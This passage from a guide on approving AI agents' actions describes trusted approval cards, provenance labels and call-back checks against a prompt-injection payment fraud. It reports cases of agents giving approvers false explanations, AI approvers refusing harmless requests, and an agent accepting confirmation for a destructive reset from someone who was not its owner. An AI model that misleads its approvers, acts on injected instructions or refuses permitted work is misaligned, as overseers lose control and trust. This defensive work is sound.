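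4. **Take the approval on a channel the agent can't write to.** The gateway sends the card directly to the approver's phone, where a passkey, a cryptographic key kept on the device, signs the approval. The agent receives only a reference number.
5. **Execute only the stored action.** The gateway runs its own copy of the approved action, once, before the approval expires. If the agent sends the reference number with different values, nothing runs.

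The binding depends on a simple comparison. If *H* is the function that computes the digest and *a* is the action on the card, the approval permits another action *a′* only if

*H*(*a′*) = *H*(*a*)

The passkey signs this digest together with the reference number and a random value that the gateway uses only once, so nobody can reuse the signature. If the manager approves a payment to Tarnbeck's old account and the agent then changes the account to 7730, the digest no longer matches and the payment fails.

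Binding each approval to an exact action is the most dependable part of the design. In tests, four attacks that take place after the approval, such as changing the values or using the approval twice, succeeded every time when the approval covered a whole session. None of them succeeded against the full gateway, which took only a few milliseconds per request.

Many developers don't get this protection from the software they build on. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten products for building agents and could measure binding in eight approval mechanisms. Three passed and one passed partially. In the other four, someone with access to the paused task, or other code running in it, could change what ran after the approval. A company should therefore test a built-in approval feature for this flaw before relying on it.

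The team also verified the design with a program that checks security proofs. The proofs rest on three assumptions: the approver decides from the card, not the agent's explanation; only the real approver can register a device; and the page displays the card accurately. When the team removed any one of these, the program found an attack. An assumption like the third failed at Bybit. The passkey signs a digest but doesn't display the action, so the approver still depends on the page to show it.

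*The Verifiable Action Card* adapts the method to agents that use websites, where an attacker may control the words on a button. The browser reads the real recipient, amount and destination from the form that the button would submit, and displays them in its own interface, where the website can't draw. Because a page can change after the approval, the browser checks the recipient and amount again as the request leaves, and stops the request if either has changed.

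### How much the card helps

Both teams compared a trusted card with a description that an attacker could influence:

| Test | Approver | Result with the description | Result with the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Verifiable Action Card*, attacks that succeeded | Simulated; refuses what the card flags as risky | 72% | 0% |
| Kodathala and colleagues, attacks that succeeded | Simulated; compares the card with the task | 54% | 3% |
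| Kodathala and colleagues, attacks that succeeded | Simulated; trusts the agent's explanation | 54% | 54%, or 5% if the card omits the explanation |
| Kodathala and colleagues, catch rate | 15 AI models | 30% | 98% |
| Kodathala and colleagues, false refusal rate | 15 AI models | 0% | 16% |

In the browser test, 78% of attacks succeeded with no approval step at all, so asking for approval with a misleading description gave almost no protection. For the 0% result, *The Verifiable Action Card* simulated the approver with a fixed rule that refused anything the card marked as risky. The result therefore shows that the software flagged every attack that reached the approval step, but not that a person would have paid attention to the flag.

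The 54% and 3% come from 609 pairings of a user's task with an injected attack. In each, the agent claimed to be doing the task while requesting the attacker's action. The simulated approver, which the team calls better than any person, compared every detail of the card with what the task required. The remaining 3% were all actions that the gateway allowed without asking for approval, such as fetching a web page. In a separate set of scripted attacks, a simulated approver that read only the main fields and sometimes missed a difference approved 10% of forged requests when shown the card and all of them when shown the agent's description.

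#### When the approver believes the explanation

The card made no difference for a simulated approver who believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible, because the card showed the agent's false explanation alongside the true recipient. Removing the explanation reduced the attacks' success rate from 54% to 5%.

This approver is an extreme case because the team programmed it to trust the text. By contrast, removing the explanation changed at most two of 34 decisions for any of the AI models. Real people presumably fall somewhere in between. Until someone tests this on people, it seems sensible to keep the explanation collapsed by default and visually separate from the facts. Removing it would be safer against a hijacked agent, but approvers sometimes need it to understand an unusual request.

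#### Why the AI models refused harmless requests

The 15 models, from nine vendors, judged 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones. Every model did better with the card than with the description. The lowest catch rate for any model was 13% with the description and 90% with the card. These results matter directly for products that use a second model to approve the agent's actions.

The 16% false refusal rate came mostly from a flaw in the test materials. To avoid using real content, the team had filled message bodies with placeholders, such as a label where the report should have been. The placeholder appeared on the card but not in the agent's description. Many models reasonably refused because the agent was about to send a placeholder instead of the report. This was the stated reason for 88 of the 103 refusals of harmless cards, and without those 88 the rate would have been about 2%. This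 flaw can't explain the high catch rate, which would still be 92% if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss.

The artifact does point to a real drawback of showing more detail on a card, which is that the approver has more to object to. At work, an approver could object to a half-finished draft or an odd file name.

#### What is known about people

Neither team tested people, and the models also had advantages that many human approvers lack. Each prompt included the user's exact request, so the models only had to detect a difference between two texts, and they had no other work to do at the same time.

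The closest evidence on people comes from the volunteer experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Replacing a short description with the exact details of the action raised the volunteers' catch rate by only about 12 percentage points, compared with 68 for the AI models. The comparison is rough because in many of the volunteers' cases the problem lay in earlier steps, not in the action itself. Still, designers should not expect a trusted card to bring a human approver's catch rate close to 98%.

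### Commands that software cannot explain

A payment has a few fields that anyone can read, but a computer command can call a script that calls another program, and the card must describe the result in terms the approver understands. Weng built a prototype that tries to do this and tested it on two public collections that other people had written.

The first contains 1,330 ways to misuse ordinary programs. The prototype let 10.0% of them pass without a warning or a request for approval. The second contains 28,798 examples of normal use, and the prototype marked 87.0% of those as uninspectable, usually because the program wasn't on its list of trusted tools. Every misuse that passed without a warning or request used a tool on the list. A longer list would reduce the needless requests but let more misuse through. Weng argues that software which only examines commands before they run can't avoid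 this trade-off.

The prototype requested approval in 90.0% of the misuse cases and 95.9% of the normal ones, so an approver could not infer danger from the request alone. Warnings that named a particular danger were more informative, appearing in about 30% of the misuse cases and about 9% of the normal ones. An approver who saw the generic "uninspectable" label on most ordinary commands would soon learn to ignore it.

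The prototype also covers only part of the method. Weng built the analysis, the display and the binding, but assumed that the agent couldn't bypass the software or tamper with the approval screen.

### Showing consequences instead of commands

Another approach is to run the command in an isolated copy of the project first, then show the approver what it did. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that does this for coding agents. Caper records which files the command changed, which protected files it read and which connections it tried to make. An AI approver compares this record with the user's task. Caper applies the changes to the real project if the approver allows the command, and discards them if not.

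The same command can be harmless in one project and destructive in another. A standard command to clear old build files, for instance, follows instructions stored in the project, and those instructions could delete the source code. The card would show the command accurately in both cases. Players in Wauters' browser game had this problem with harmless-sounding project scripts.

To test this, the team created 102 tasks in which an ordinary tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of the safe twins. On a broader benchmark of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 6.7% with Caper and at least 14.8% with the others.

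The approver needed to see what the command had done. When the same AI model had to predict the effects by reading the command and its files, it prevented about as much harm, but it blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. It often blocked both versions because it couldn't be sure what either would do. A company that asks an AI model to summarize a command's "likely impact" may therefore get cautious guesses that are wrong for most harmless commands.

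A trial run only works for actions whose effects stay inside the isolated copy, which rules out making a bank transfer or sending an email. The team also didn't test attackers who adapted to the trial run. The approver was an AI model, so the results don't show how much the report would help a person. Based on their survey of 203 developers, Wu and colleagues recommend a similar preview of the files and resources an action will affect, but they leave it to future studies to test whether this improves decisions.

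*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* provides the best evidence from human approvers on the effect of showing them an action's consequences. It compared a full log with a screen that organized the same facts around their combined effect. The screen showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the action would send it to the auditor. Approvers could open the evidence for each claim, and they decided for themselves whether the effect broke the rule.

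After statistical adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful requests when they saw the statement of consequences, but the uncertainty ranged from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When the harm depended on several linked steps, people approved seven of 30 harmful requests both with and without the statement. The paper also warns that approvers may believe a confident summary that is wrong, which the experiment didn't test. Stating consequences is promising, mainly because it saves approvers from having to work them out, but the evidence that it improves their decisions is still weak.

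### The trusted card for the supplier payment

Suppose that the company in the Tarnbeck example lets its agent request payments to new accounts, and has installed a trusted card with binding. The finance manager would see something like this:

| Pay €48,200.00 to account ending 7730 | |
|---|---|
| Action | One bank transfer; this approval works once and expires today |
| Amount | €48,200.00 |
| Account | Full account number, ending 7730 |
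| Payee name on the payment | "Tarnbeck Packaging" |
| Warning | First payment to this account. The last payment to this supplier went to the account ending 2215. |
| Agent's explanation | Untrusted, may be false (closed; select to read) |
| | Refuse / Approve |

This screen is better than the original request. The agent can't hide the account number, change it after approval, or present its own explanation as fact. The warning is more prominent, and some managers would stop and call the supplier.

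But the payment is fraudulent even though every fact on the card is correct. A manager who knows that suppliers sometimes change banks may read the whole card carefully, open the explanation, find that it accounts for the warning, and approve the payment. The company can therefore lose €48,200 even when all four conditions of Consent Integrity hold.

Stricter risk flags wouldn't solve this. The software in *The Verifiable Action Card* marks a payment as risky if the recipient or amount doesn't appear in the user's instruction. It blocked no legitimate tasks in the tests, but in those tasks either the user had supplied such details or no outside recipient was involved. An accounts-payable agent gets its account numbers and amounts from invoices, so this rule would flag almost every payment it makes. Checking account numbers against the supplier's record would produce fewer flags, but every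 genuine change of bank would still look the same as the fraud.

A plausible value is hard to reject. In Kodathala and colleagues' test, AI models shown the card caught 88% of attacks that openly substituted one value for another, their lowest rate for any type of attack, even though they could compare the value with the user's request. The finance manager can compare the new account number only with the old one, and the agent has already explained why they differ.

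## Showing the approver where the request came from

The finance manager's card shows that account 7730 is new, but not how the number got into the payment. To find that out, she needs provenance, the recorded origin of a request and of each value in it. She could then see who wanted the payment and who supplied each value.

In the Tarnbeck case, the finance department had told the agent to pay invoices that match an order, so the company wanted the payment. The purchase order confirmed the amount, but the account number came from a stranger's email. One label for the whole request, such as "requested by finance" or "based on an email", would hide the fact that a company instruction contains an outsider's account number.

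### How the origin gets lost

Suppose the email reads "we have moved to a new bank" and the agent's request reads "The supplier's bank details have changed." The agent has turned a claim by whoever sent the email into a statement by the company's own system. It can do this without being hijacked, because leaving out "according to an email" is a normal way to shorten a message.

*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) measured how this kind of loss affects AI models that approve other agents' actions. Eleven models judged 40 risky actions, such as giving a contractor access to a dashboard. One version of the note accompanying each action attributed the claim of authorization to another agent and marked it as unverified, while the other stated only that the action was authorized. With the second version, approval rates rose from 5% to 60% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 9% to 98% for Qwen2.5-14B, and from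 48% to nearly 100% for GPT-4o-mini.

The marking can disappear without an attacker removing it. Models lost the unverified status in 10% to 13% of cases when they summarized such notes, and in 36% to 90%, depending on the model, when they shortened them for storage in an agent's memory. Hu then connected a summarizer, a memory and an approver, and tested three approvers this way. They allowed 57% to 81% of the risky actions, compared with at most 5% when they saw the original marking.

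A better summarizer kept some wording about the status in 98% of cases, but the approvers still allowed 43% to 48% of the risky actions. A caveat can stay in a note but become separated from the claim it belongs to, so Hu recommends storing the status as structured data attached to the claim. The approvers were all models rather than people, most of them small, and a current frontier model might do better. But a finance manager who reads "the details have changed" has no more information about the source than these models had.

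### What the record should hold

For each request, a useful record has five entries:

| Entry | What the approver learns | Where software can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction served | Whose task the agent is doing, in that person's words | The stored user message or standing instruction |
| Source of each value | Who supplied the amount, the account and the recipient | The tool that returned the value, and the document it came from |
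| Time of arrival | Whether the value is old and often used, or came in this morning | The mail server's or database's own timestamp |
| Authentication | Whether the message really came from the domain it appears to come from | The mail server's checks |
| Conflicts | Whether the value disagrees with something the company already knew | A comparison with the supplier record |

The authentication entry is easy to misread. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that mail servers can authenticate sender addresses under DMARC, a standard that lets a domain's owner specify what should happen to mail that fails the checks. A pass means that the message came from a system entitled to send mail for that domain. A fraudster who registers a domain that resembles the supplier's can pass the check for their own domain. The card should therefore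 show which domain passed and whether it matches the one on the supplier's record.

### Why the agent can't keep the record itself

If the agent fills in the origin of a request, that origin is only another of the agent's claims. The approval card that Kodathala and colleagues built has a line showing where a request came from, such as the user's own message, but labels this "asserted by the agent, not verified". They don't count rules that depend on this line as a defense.

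*Agent-Sentry* (2026), a system in which a second model reviews risky actions, gives the reviewer the source of each value and an excerpt from that source. It also warns the reviewer that an agent sometimes follows an instruction it has read but attributes the value to the user, so it provides the material the agent read but didn't cite. An approval record should include this material too, at least behind a link, because the agent may never have mentioned the email that caused a payment.

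Software can try to work out the origin afterwards by comparing texts. *The Verifiable Action Card*, for example, looks for the recipient and amount in the user's instruction. This needs no cooperation from the agent, but it can miss a recipient whom the user described in other words. An attacker can also choose an address that contains a name from the user's task, so the software has to check the domain as well.

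Recording the origin when the data arrives is more dependable. Costa and colleagues put a wrapper around each tool to label the data it returns before any model reads it. The label then has to stay with the data through every later step, including when a value is copied into a spreadsheet and read back the next day. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a file inherits the history of everything that went into it. The paper's automated check detected 86% of multi-step violations, but only 60% without those links between files and 64% when it received only part of the event log. A card should therefore show a missing origin as "unknown" rather than leave the line blank.

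Weng does something similar for code. If an agent downloads a script and later runs it, the approval screen describes the action as running code from the internet, even though the script is by then a local file. However, the method trusts a build tool as a whole and doesn't trace every outside component the tool brings in.

### Labels that follow the data

Computer scientists call this method information-flow control. Software attaches a label to each piece of data, and anything computed from the data inherits the label. If *z* is computed from *x* and *y*, then

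writers(*z*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*)

trust(*z*) = the lower of trust(*x*) and trust(*y*)

Here, "writers" means everyone who could have influenced the value. If an agent combines a purchase order with an email, the result's writers are the purchasing department and the email's sender, and the result is only as trustworthy as the email. Ordinary processing cannot raise the trust level or remove a writer.

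It is difficult to trace a language model's request to its source. A spreadsheet formula uses particular cells, but a model's output may depend on anything in its context (all the text it has been given so far). Once a model has read one untrusted email, it is safest to assume that the email may have influenced everything the model writes afterward.

Two systems from 2025 get around this by keeping outside text away from the model that makes the plan. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, uses two models and an interpreter, a program that executes the plan one step at a time. *CaMeLoT* (2026) and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describe how the parts fit together. For the Tarnbeck invoice, it would work roughly like this:

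1. The planning model sees only the finance department's instruction. It writes a short program: fetch new invoices, extract the payee, amount and account, and pay.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts the account number.
3. The interpreter stores the number with a record of where it came from and who may read it. The planning model never reads the email.
4. Before the payment runs, the interpreter checks these records against the company's policy. If the policy forbids account numbers from email, the payment stops or goes to an approver.

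The email can't add a step to the plan, because the planner never reads it. It can still supply a false account number, which the quarantined model may extract as instructed without detecting that it's false. But the number is labeled with its source whether the agent has been duped or hijacked, so the method works in both cases. Few other defenses against false stories have this advantage, since most depend on a model detecting the lie.

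FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, is more flexible. It hides a value from the planner only if reading it would lower the trust level of the planner's context. The planner can pass a hidden value to a tool without reading it, query a quarantined model about it, or read it, which tightens the limits on what the planner may do afterwards. The planner can also restrict the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer. It could then detect that an email announces new bank details and start the company's procedure for such changes without reading anything else the attacker wrote. The design allows a policy to accept such answers because one bit leaves little room for an injected instruction, although the team didn't include this feature in its main tests.

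### What tracking costs, and what it saves

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Against an ordinary agent without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded. With policy checks, none did. The price was unfinished work:

| Tasks completed with GPT-4o, no attack | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
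| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent, one label for its whole context | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

The tasks in the banking column are the closest to accounts payable. Many of them require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as paying a bill. Once the agent has read the file, the policy blocks the payment. The method can't distinguish a genuine bill from a false one, so it treats both as untrusted.

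Better models reduce the loss in completed tasks. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%, because o1 was better at working with hidden values. Both models are old now, and current ones would probably lose less. CaMeL's developers reported a smaller drop on the same benchmark, from 84% of tasks completed by an undefended system to 77% with CaMeL. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects that CaMeL writes its plans in a form of Python, whose features make it hard to prove much about where information flows.

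In these tests, a blocked action counts as a failure. A company could send it to an approver instead, and labels then reduce the number of requests. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) counted the approvals needed on AgentDojo with the model o3-mini. An agent that asked before every consequential action needed an average of 48.2 approvals over its completed tasks. Using one label for the whole context cut this to 32.4, and FIDES cut it to 18.8. All three completed similar numbers of tasks. The team's successor to FIDES, Prudentia, tells the planner about the policies so that it can avoid breaking them. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, and completed slightly fewer tasks (73% compared with 76%).

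Prudentia needs fewer approvals partly because of a feature that would be dangerous in the Tarnbeck case. The agent can ask the user to endorse a document, after which the system treats everything in it as trusted. If an email contains ten small jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But a manager who endorsed the fraudulent email would have accepted its account number before seeing a payment, and no later check would stop the payment. Endorsement makes sense for a to-do list from a colleague, but a company shouldn't offer it for messages that can contain payment details. Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar shortcut for releasing confidential data, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation.

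CaMeLoT, another successor to CaMeL, adds temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before it runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) adapts CaMeL's design to agents that work together, where one agent's output becomes another's input.

### When every request carries a warning

An accounts-payable agent reads outside mail all day. If the system used one label for the agent's whole context, nearly every payment it requests would carry the warning "influenced by outside content". The warning would be accurate, but approvers would soon stop noticing it.

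The warning label's usefulness depends on which requests carry it. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of 10,000 payments are fraudulent. If all 10,000 carry the label, one labeled payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and the label doesn't help the approver identify the frauds. If the label appears only when an outsider supplied an account number that differs from the supplier record, it might cover 200 payments, including all ten frauds. One labeled payment in 20 would then be fraudulent, which gives the approver a good reason to check.

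To do this, the software has to label each value separately and take into account what it is for. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) built such a system, called PACT, and describe it in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*. PACT gives every field of a tool call a role. A web page may supply "content", such as a message body, but not a "target", such as a recipient or bank account. If a user asks the agent to email a summary of a website, the site can influence the text of the email but not who receives it.

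Roles mattered as much as labels. When Fan and colleagues required every field to come from the user, whatever its role, their agent completed 14.4% of AgentDojo tasks. When the requirement depended on the field's role, it completed 18.6%, close to the 20.6% that the same weak model completed with no defense. In a separate controlled test, the system blocked every attack when it tracked origins across steps but only 80% when it discarded them between steps.

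On the three strongest models in the study, the results were:

| Defense | Tasks completed | Attack tasks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46–60% | 89–96% |
| FIDES | 49–56% | 89–96% |
| CaMeL | 29–31% | 100% |
| PACT | 38–46% | 100% |

PACT kept more of the agent's usefulness than CaMeL did, but the comparison used only 27 attack tasks, and the undefended models already resisted 24 to 26 of them. The other systems also did worse in this comparison than in their own developers' tests. Fan and colleagues describe FIDES and CaMeL as judging each tool call as a whole, but Costa and colleagues explain that FIDES can require a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted message. The case for labeling single values is strong, but this evidence doesn't show that PACT was the first system to do it or how much better it is.

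Labels on single values are also harder to get right. PACT identifies origins automatically, first by exact matching, then with rules, and finally with a language model for unclear cases. On 20 real tools, it identified the correct origin 77.4% of the time. If a card showed four values and the errors were independent, all four origins would be right on only about 36% of cards. Fan and colleagues name over-labeling of tool outputs as the most important remaining failure. A company with a handful of payment tools should write these rules by hand rather than have software infer them.

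Labeling only the values doesn't show the approver who prompted the action. An attacker's email might persuade an agent to pay a genuine invoice twice, or to pay it now instead of next month. Every value would have a trusted source, and only the decision to act would come from the attacker. PACT doesn't cover such attacks. FIDES labels the decision to call a tool separately from each value, and an approver needs to know the source of both. If the planner has read outside text, the card should show that an outsider may have prompted the action, even when the payee and amount are correct.

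### Do people use origin labels?

Web browsers provide the best-known test. For years, they displayed a company's legal name beside the web address if its site had an extended-validation certificate, which required checks on the company's identity. Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019) removed this display for some Chrome users in a large field experiment, reported in *The Web's Identity Crisis*. Most measures of what people did on websites stayed the same. The team also tested 14 variations of browsers' identity displays in surveys, and none significantly improved people's understanding of who ran a login page. In 2019, Chrome and Firefox moved the company name from the address bar to a panel that users have to open.

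That display signaled safety, so people had to notice when it was missing. Warnings about a problem have worked better. *End-to-End Measurements of Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) found that only nine of 35 email providers showed a visual warning on messages whose sender they couldn't verify. In the study's own phishing test, such a warning reduced risky clicks but didn't eliminate them. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that warnings on suspicious emails were effective.

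Those warnings appeared on messages that software had some reason to distrust. Many companies also put an "external sender" banner on all outside mail, so an accounts-payable clerk sees it on almost every supplier's email, including the genuine ones. That makes the banner more like a source label on every approval request than a spoofing warning. There is little evidence on how these blanket banners affect behavior.

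No published experiment appears to have tested origin labels on agents' approval requests with human approvers. The closest is the volunteer experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Its fuller screen added both the user's restriction and a full log that included where files came from, so the separate effect of showing the origin is unknown. Participants' ratings of their workload also rose with that screen, from 32 to 44 on a 100-point scale. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing labels and origins to approvers, but leave the design of such a screen to future work.

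The evidence on AI approvers is mixed. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) found that models respond to written cues about a source but are still partly influenced by sources that have no authority. In Hu's connected test, the "unverified" marking made the three approvers refuse risky actions, but they also refused 47%, 57% and 100% of the safe ones. The marking made them more cautious in general but didn't help them tell safe requests from risky ones.

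### The supplier request with its provenance

With a provenance record, the company's trusted card could look like this:

| Pay €48,200.00 to account ending 7730 | |
|---|---|
| **Conflict** | **This account came from an email received today at 08:42. The supplier record lists the account ending 2215.** |
| Sender of that email | Authenticated, but for a domain that is not on Tarnbeck's record |
| Instruction served | "Pay invoices that match a purchase order" (finance department, standing instruction) |
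| Amount | From the invoice; matches the purchase order |
| Confirmed by an employee | Account number: no |
| Agent's explanation | Untrusted, may be false (closed; select to read) |
| | Refuse / Approve |

The only warning on the earlier card was that this was the first payment to the account. This card shows her that the only basis for the change is an email someone sent this morning, so she knows to find out whether Tarnbeck sent it.

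The conflict comes first because it is the only line that should be rare. The other origins are ordinary, so the card could keep most of them collapsed until she opens them. Software can check the sender's domain against the supplier record without any judgment, however, so the company could automatically hold the payment if they don't match, instead of relying on her to notice. Showing her the mismatch makes sense only if suppliers often have good reasons to write from unfamiliar domains.

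### When the supplier's real mailbox has been taken over

If the fraudster had stolen the password to Tarnbeck's own mailbox and replied in the thread about the November delivery, the sender line would change to something like "Authenticated; this address has written to the company since 2023". The payment would still go to the fraudster, even though every origin shown on the card was accurate.

The record correctly identifies the mailbox that sent the email, but the manager wants to know who wrote it. In information-flow control terms, the possible writers include anyone who has the mailbox password. The label "from Tarnbeck" leaves those people out. "Sent from Tarnbeck's mailbox" is more accurate, though a busy manager may well read both labels the same way.

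A label like this could even make matters worse, because "authenticated" may settle doubts the manager might otherwise have had about the email. Source information backfired with one of Hu's models, which approved 4% of the risky actions when nobody claimed they were authorized and 99% when a note included the claim but marked it as unverified. Nobody knows whether human approvers react similarly to a familiar sender. Until someone tests this, a failed authentication check should count against a request but a passed one shouldn't count in its favor, so the card could show only failed checks.

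The conflict line is more reliable because, whoever wrote the email, the account number still came from an email and still differs from the one in the supplier record. A company can therefore base its rule on the kind of source instead of on how trustworthy the sender seems. PACT lets a company list the origins that may never supply a given field. If "email" is on the list for account numbers, a message from the supplier's real mailbox fails the check just as a stranger's does. Tarnbeck's mailbox can still supply delivery dates and invoice numbers, where false information would do less harm.

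Such a rule also needs an exception for genuine changes. PACT allows a trusted procedure to clear one value for one purpose, while the record keeps the value's original source. For a change of bank account, that procedure could be a call to the supplier on a number the company already had. The record would still show that the new account details came from an email, but the call would also support them.

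All of this depends on the supplier record being right. In the Baltimore fraud, the fraudster's contact details were already in the city's records, so a card that checked the bank change against those records would have used the fraudster's details. The card should therefore also show where the record's entries came from. If Tarnbeck's phone number was changed last week because of an email, the manager should see that before anyone calls it.

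## Checking the reason outside the agent's channel

The provenance record shows the finance manager that account 7730 came from an email, but she still has to find out whether Tarnbeck changed its bank. She would learn almost nothing by asking the agent for more detail, although that is the easiest thing to do.

### Why the agent can't confirm its own story

A duped agent would search its material and find the same email again. It might reply that the supplier announced the change this morning, gave a merger as the reason and attached a letter from the new bank. The attacker wrote all of this supporting detail. A hijacked agent could give whatever answer the attacker wanted. Either way, the amount of detail depends on the attacker's effort and has little to do with whether the story is true.

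Kodathala and colleagues recount a case from *Agents of Chaos* in which an agent asked for confirmation before a destructive reset and then "double-checked". Both times, the person who confirmed was the one who had requested the reset in the same conversation, and wasn't the agent's owner. They also cite a 2025 study by Za and colleagues, in which agents' justifications made monitors more likely to approve actions that broke policy.

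A second agent that reads the same email can't verify the reason any better than the first. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 39.1% of practitioners used another tool or agent to check an agent's work. Such a check can catch a coding error because the checker can examine the code, but rereading an email won't show who owns a bank account.

The manager can still ask the agent questions to find out what to check. If she asks which document the account number came from, she can open that document herself. She should treat the answer as a lead and look for the evidence elsewhere.

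### A procedure for high-stakes requests

When a request could do serious harm, the approver can follow four steps:

1. Match the request to a task that a person assigned, using a record the agent can't edit.
2. Compare the key values, such as the account or the list of files, with a record that existed before the request.
3. Contact the person whose wish or claim the request depends on, through a route the company already knew.
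4. Approve if the checks agree, refuse if one of them contradicts the request, and otherwise hold it.

Here is how the steps might go for the supplier payment and for a request to delete customer records:

| Step | Tarnbeck payment | Deleting old customer records |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Finance did ask the agent to pay matching invoices | The ticket asks only for the removal of test accounts |
| Record | The supplier record lists a different account | The list of files includes real customers |
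| Contact | Call Tarnbeck on the number in its contract | Ask the ticket's author in person |
| Decision | Hold until Tarnbeck answers | Refuse, unless the author can explain the difference |

The first step can catch a hijacked agent that has left its task, but the Tarnbeck payment passes that step. The second step shows that something has changed, but only the third can show whether the change is genuine.

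The approval screen should have a "hold" button. If it offers only "approve" and "refuse", a manager who can't reach the supplier before lunch has to either block a payment that is probably genuine or let it through unchecked. The software should also treat no answer as a hold, never as approval.

### Calling back on a known number

There seems to be no published measurement of how much call-backs reduce fraud. The case for them rests on official advice and on frauds in which nobody called back. The UK Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week* advises people to hang up on anyone who claims to be from their bank and asks for money, then contact the organization using its public contact details.

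At the time of its 2025 loss, Baltimore did not require employees to verify a supplier's contacts or bank changes by phone, according to CBS News. Employees contacted the real contractor only after both payments had gone out, and it did not know that anyone had changed its account information. A call a month earlier would presumably have revealed the fraud, if employees had used a number the fraudster hadn't supplied.

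An incoming call is not enough to verify a request. In an earlier Baltimore fraud, which CBS News also covered, someone claiming to be a supplier's chief financial officer phoned the finance department in January 2021 to discuss a change of bank. The city paid $376,213 to the new account within days. A familiar voice isn't good evidence either. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* reports that voice cloning has become part of business email compromise.

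The manager should take Tarnbeck's phone number from a signed contract or another document older than the request, and the agent should have no part in finding the number, placing the call or recording the result. She should also ask which account Tarnbeck wants the money in rather than read out the new account number for confirmation, because a busy clerk might say yes to "ending 7730, is that right?" without looking. Like number matching for logins, the open question requires an answer that the real supplier has and the attacker can't provide.

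### Payee-name checks

A payee-name check compares the name on a payment with the account holder's name. The UK version is called Confirmation of Payee. If the names don't match, the payer gets a warning and decides whether to go ahead.

This is the one check here with a measured effect on fraud. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Confirmation of Payee* (2022) compared the six large banking groups required to introduce the check with providers that hadn't. Between the third quarters of 2020 and 2021, the kinds of scam the check can affect fell by about 10% in value and 35% in number at the six groups, relative to the other providers. The number fell more than the value, which suggests that the check stopped small frauds more often than large ones, so 10% may be the better guide for a payment of €48,200.

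These figures measure changes in the amount of fraud, not catch rates, and may partly reflect fraudsters moving elsewhere. In 2021, providers without the check handled less than 10% of transactions but accounted for 20% to 30% of the relevant scams by value. *IBAN-name checks can increase confidence in instant payments* (2023), a summary of a study that the Austrian central bank (OeNB) helped write, reports a wider gap in the UK, where fraud fell 10% at banks with the check and rose over 60% at banks without it. That would be a fall of about 44% relative to banks without the check, so the two sources presumably used different data. The summary also reports that invoice fraud fell significantly at one Dutch bank with the check, while fraudulent payments moved across borders.

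Fraudsters now have fewer accounts without name checks to move to. Confirmation of Payee covers more than 99% of payments in the UK's main instant system. Betaalvereniging Nederland announced in *Super-fast and secure transfers between all euro countries from now on* that the Dutch name check would work for accounts in all euro countries from October 9, 2025.

The check could protect a company better than the early UK figures suggest, because a company can make its payment software hold every mismatched payment, whereas bank customers could ignore the warning. In Baltimore, the receiving bank noticed a mismatch only after the money had arrived. The name in the check must come from the supplier record, because an agent that supplies both the name and the account number may have taken both from the attacker's email. Companies that pay in batches should also ask their bank whether it checks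 every payee. Many of the people interviewed for the OeNB study wanted bulk payments exempted.

The check can also catch an agent's honest mistakes, such as a misread digit. In the first full year of checks at the six banking groups, the value of payments that UK customers accidentally sent to the wrong account fell by over 35%.

A match is weak evidence that a payment is safe, because a fraudster may be able to open an account under a similar company name. Some mismatches are also innocent, as when a supplier trades under one name and banks under another. The manager should therefore call Tarnbeck about a new account whatever the result.

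### Waiting periods

A waiting period is a fixed delay before a payment goes out. It gives the manager time to check the agent's reason and makes a deadline less persuasive, but the manager still has to do the check. The Tarnbeck invoice is due on Friday. If the supplier charged 10% annual interest on late payments, paying a day late would cost only about €13.

The UK has used delay as a defense since October 30, 2024, when a new law gave payment providers more time to hold a payment they suspect is fraudulent. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, did not cover this law, so the law's effect remains unmeasured.

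The FBI's recovery team, which tries to freeze money after it has been sent, handled 3,900 incidents in 2025 and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that criminals had tried to steal, or 58%, according to Security Point Break (2026). That rate probably overstates what an average victim would recover, because it covers only cases that reached the team, and victims who notice a fraud late may not ask for help.

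Baltimore's experience suggests that speed matters a great deal in recovering a fraudulent payment. In 2025, the city sent one payment on February 21 and another on March 10, and the fraudster's bank raised the alarm on March 13. The city recovered an amount equal to the second payment and lost an amount equal to the first. In the 2021 fraud, only $38,730, about a tenth of what the city had paid, was left when the bank froze the account. Holding a payment for a day is much safer than counting on getting it back.

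### A second approver
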